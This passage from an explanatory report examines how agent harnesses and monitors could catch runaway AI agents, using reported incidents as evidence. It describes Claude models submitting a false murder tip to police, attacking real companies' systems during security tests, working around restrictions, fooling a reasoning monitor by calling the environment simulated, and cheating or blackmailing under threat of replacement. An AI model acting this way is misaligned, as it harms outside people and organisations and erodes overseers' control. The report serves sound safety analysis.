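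The options match some restarts that researchers have tested. Restoring only the files gives Claude a clean copy of the code but keeps its memory of what failed. Restoring only the conversation keeps the edits but drops the reasoning that led to them, much like the restarts by Wang and colleagues that lost the fewest good runs. In Claude Code, the user must notice that the run has gone wrong and decide when to restore.

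This checkpoint spacing suits conversations better than long runs. An agent that works for three hours on one message has a single checkpoint, from before it started. If it makes a mistake in the third hour, rewinding the files also discards the first two hours of good edits. With the save times and failure rates in the earlier example, Young's formula gives an interval of a few minutes between saves. An operator can come closer to that by having the agent commit its work regularly with Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code. Anthropic says checkpoints don't replace Git.

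Rewinding also doesn't undo everything Claude did. Like any return to a checkpoint, it can't recall a sent email. In the user's own files, it reverses only edits that Claude made with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands, so it doesn't restore a file that Claude deleted with `rm`. It usually doesn't reverse edits by *subagents*, the helper agents to which Claude can delegate part of a task, or changes that other programs made at the same time. After a long run that included all of these kinds of changes, a rewind can leave a mixture of old and new files that never existed together and may not work.

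## Reported runaway episodes and what could have caught them

Reports of agents that overspent or did damage give a rough check on which of these rules would have helped. Outsiders rarely get the full record of such a run, so they can't test a monitor on it. But the sequence of events is often clear enough to work out whether there was any signal a trigger could have detected.

### Two unexpected bills

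Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught one of his agents wasting $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. According to a blog post about the same episode, Churchill (2026), *The token wallet that refilled itself*, Jenkins had set the agent's prepaid balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so the balance did not limit spending.

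A hard cap would have worked only at a suitable level. A cap of $1,000 would have allowed the whole reported loss, but if a normal weekend cost $50, a cap of $150 would have cut the loss by 85%. The earliest reliable signal was probably the rate of spending, which a harness can calculate without estimating progress. A loop detector would have fired only if the agent was repeating itself, and agents can also waste money by doing sensible work in an expensive way.

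A second, less well-documented case appears in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), a second-hand account of an agent that rented five large cloud servers in May 2026 to scan a hobbyists' network. Amazon billed the agent's operator $6,531 for 24 hours and later reduced the bill to $1,894. According to Cross, a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, and the agent needed no approval and had no spending limit.

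The bill was for cloud services, so a cap on tokens would not have limited it. Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's own tokens from the resources its actions commit. The agent may have been making good progress, because the servers were far more powerful than the job required. A limit on the size of servers it could rent would have blocked these servers before the agent spent any money on them.

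### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated Anthropic process that invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form with a made-up claim that it recalled someone matching the description in the area at the time.

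Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody stopped the run. The police system marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials haven't explained, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic shut down the process and added a validation step for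 future tests. It has also turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

A progress estimate would have been useless here, because submitting the form completed the task the model had set itself. A single submission also contains no repetition for a loop detector to find and uses almost none of a budget. The only useful signal was that the model was about to send a claim to an outside organisation. A rule that held every form for approval would have triggered in time. It would also have held many harmless forms, but an operator can tolerate that when the process exists to produce examples.

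### Working around a restriction

Anthropic disclosed the false tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a wider review of its models' conduct. The review covers four categories of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of Claude's web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

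Most of the reported episodes were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence". In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company defines this as behaviour in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The false tip doesn't fit this definition well, since accounts of it mention no restriction that blocked the model. A trigger that detected only blocked agents would probably have missed it.

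Loop detectors are poorly suited to catching persistence, because a persistent agent tries something different after each failure, as good agents also do. The agent that Li and colleagues followed through a search for a headmaster found the answer only after abandoning its first approach. A harness that halted every agent at its first refused request would end many such runs. The harness would do better to check whether the agent's new route leads to what the restriction protects. For example, if a website refuses to release data without payment, the harness could require approval for any later attempt to get the same data elsewhere.

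### Attacks on real companies during security tests

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

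- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
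- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the recording, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

There was some warning in each run before the damage. The earliest was contact with the internet, which the prompt had ruled out. A harness could have stopped the run there with a check that required no knowledge of the task. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

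Another warning sign was that Opus 4.7, according to CPO Magazine, at first failed in several attempts on the fictional company. A monitor for stuck agents might have reacted to those failures. The clearest warning sign came in the Opus 4.6 run, where the agent tried to end the task and couldn't. An agent's request to stop is much like the "impossible" answer that Lin and colleagues tested as a way to save tokens, and honouring it here might have prevented a break-in.

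Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 recordings after the tests. The search missed the Opus 4.6 run, which took place in January and was not discovered until August. Since then, the company has deployed a classifier that reacts when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

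### Which triggers would have fired in time

The table gives a judgement for each episode, based on the sequence of events rather than on replays.

| Episode | Progress or success estimate | Loop detector | Spending cap | Restriction on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend token bill | Only if the agent was failing | Only if it repeated itself | Yes, if set low enough | Probably not |
| Cloud servers | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it covered cloud services | Yes, a limit on server size |
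| False police tip | No | No | No | Yes, if it covered forms |
| Mythos 5's malicious software | Perhaps while the agent was blocked | Unlikely | Only if it ended the run before publication | Yes, network isolation |
| Opus 4.7's attacks | Perhaps, after the early failures | Unlikely | Only if it ended the run before the attack | Yes, network isolation |

Spending accumulates, so an operator who notices a runaway bill at $300 instead of $100 has lost another $200 but can still prevent further spending. In the three harmful episodes, the useful signals were single events, such as a first connection or a form about to be submitted, and an alarm one step later would have been too late to prevent that event's effects.

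Restrictions look very good in this table partly because the right one is easy to name afterwards. Anthropic did restrict the model that sent the false tip, but its list of forbidden actions covered purchases and logins and left out forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, but would have caused more interruptions to harmless work.

Anthropic also tested newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the automatic approval check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Because these tests used known incidents, they don't show how often the monitors would interrupt legitimate work.

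One type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after a run, missed the worst case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that there was no real harm. Advani's judges similarly accepted agents' confident closing messages. A monitor meant to prevent harm is safer if it relies on what the agent does, such as which addresses it contacts.

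### Whether blocked agents take more unsafe shortcuts

Anthropic's finding that most of its cases involved persistence suggests that an agent becomes more dangerous when something blocks it, but establishing this would also require the number of blocked agents that behaved well. Suppose 100,000 runs produce ten incidents, eight of them in runs that hit a restriction. If 80,000 of the runs hit one, the incident rate is one in 10,000 whether or not the agent was blocked. If only 10,000 hit one, blocked runs are 36 times as likely to end in an incident. Even then, halting every blocked run would interrupt 1,250 runs for each incident prevented.

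The closest experiments come from the same assessment of the security tests. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Blocked agents can therefore take unsafe shortcuts often, at a rate that depends heavily on the model. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of being blocked, because every model faced the same obstacle. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give one model two versions of a task, only one of which has a legitimate solution, and compare how often it leaves the permitted systems.

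The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what their 30% means for real systems.

Anthropic also reran parts of the Opus 4.7 recording with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence that its surroundings were real grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Clear limits may therefore reduce shortcuts in some models even when the task is no easier.

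Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes an experiment on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they labelled "desperation", that rose under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. This fits the hypothesis, but one of the pressures was the threat of being replaced, which is quite different from a missing password or a failed login.

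Training could be part of the explanation. If a training task is broken and has no legitimate solution, a model may earn a reward only by finding a way around it. Anthropic's checks flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix for broken design, misconfiguration or exploitable rewards, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. However, Anthropic found no single root cause for the way Mythos 5 misread the evidence around it, and such biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

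### When harm looks like progress

A blocked agent no longer appears stuck once it finds an unsafe workaround. Mythos 5 first failed to get the account it needed. It then got one, published its software, gained credentials and entered a database, and a count of completed subgoals would have risen at each of these steps. The success estimate might have risen too, if the verifier accepted the hidden data without checking where it came from.

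A trigger designed to save money can therefore prevent this kind of harm only if it fires after the agent is blocked and before it starts the workaround. Suppose an agent hits a restriction at step 40, tries legitimate alternatives until step 55 and breaks the rules at step 56. At its lower threshold, the CUSUM detector in the earlier example needs about 13 steps to detect a stuck agent, so it would raise an alarm around step 53, just before the violation. At the threshold that keeps false alarms at least 1,000 steps apart on average, it needs about 30 steps, which would put the alarm around step 70. But from step 56 the agent would seem to be making progress again, so the alarm might never come.

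This is still an inference from the order of events. Researchers could test it by running existing progress and failure monitors on the full Mythos 5 recording, which Anthropic has published. That would show whether the monitors' scores improved as the attack went on, though one recording would not give an error rate.

### Which episodes become public

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often agents run out of control, because the rates depend almost entirely on which runs are counted. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards were off. In Anthropic's first search, six of about 141,000 recordings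 (0.004%) contained an attack on a real system. The two counts cover different models, tasks and degrees of severity, and neither is an estimate for ordinary use.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of deception, covert action or disregard for users' intentions in 180,000 transcripts. That rate, about 0.4%, applies to agents in general only if the transcripts are typical.

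Most of the harmful episodes here involve Claude because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. That doesn't show its models are more prone to such behaviour than others, since a company that never searches has nothing to disclose. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. The police learned of the false tip only from Anthropic, even though the outside organisation it affected had kept a copy in its records.

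Reports of waste have a different bias, toward large single losses. A thousand failed runs that each waste $7 cost more in total than one $6,531 bill, but they are unlikely to make the news. Successful interruptions are also easy to miss. When a spending cap stops a run at $50 or a blocked connection prevents an attack, there is usually no incident to report, so these accounts contain many examples of missing controls and very few of controls that worked.
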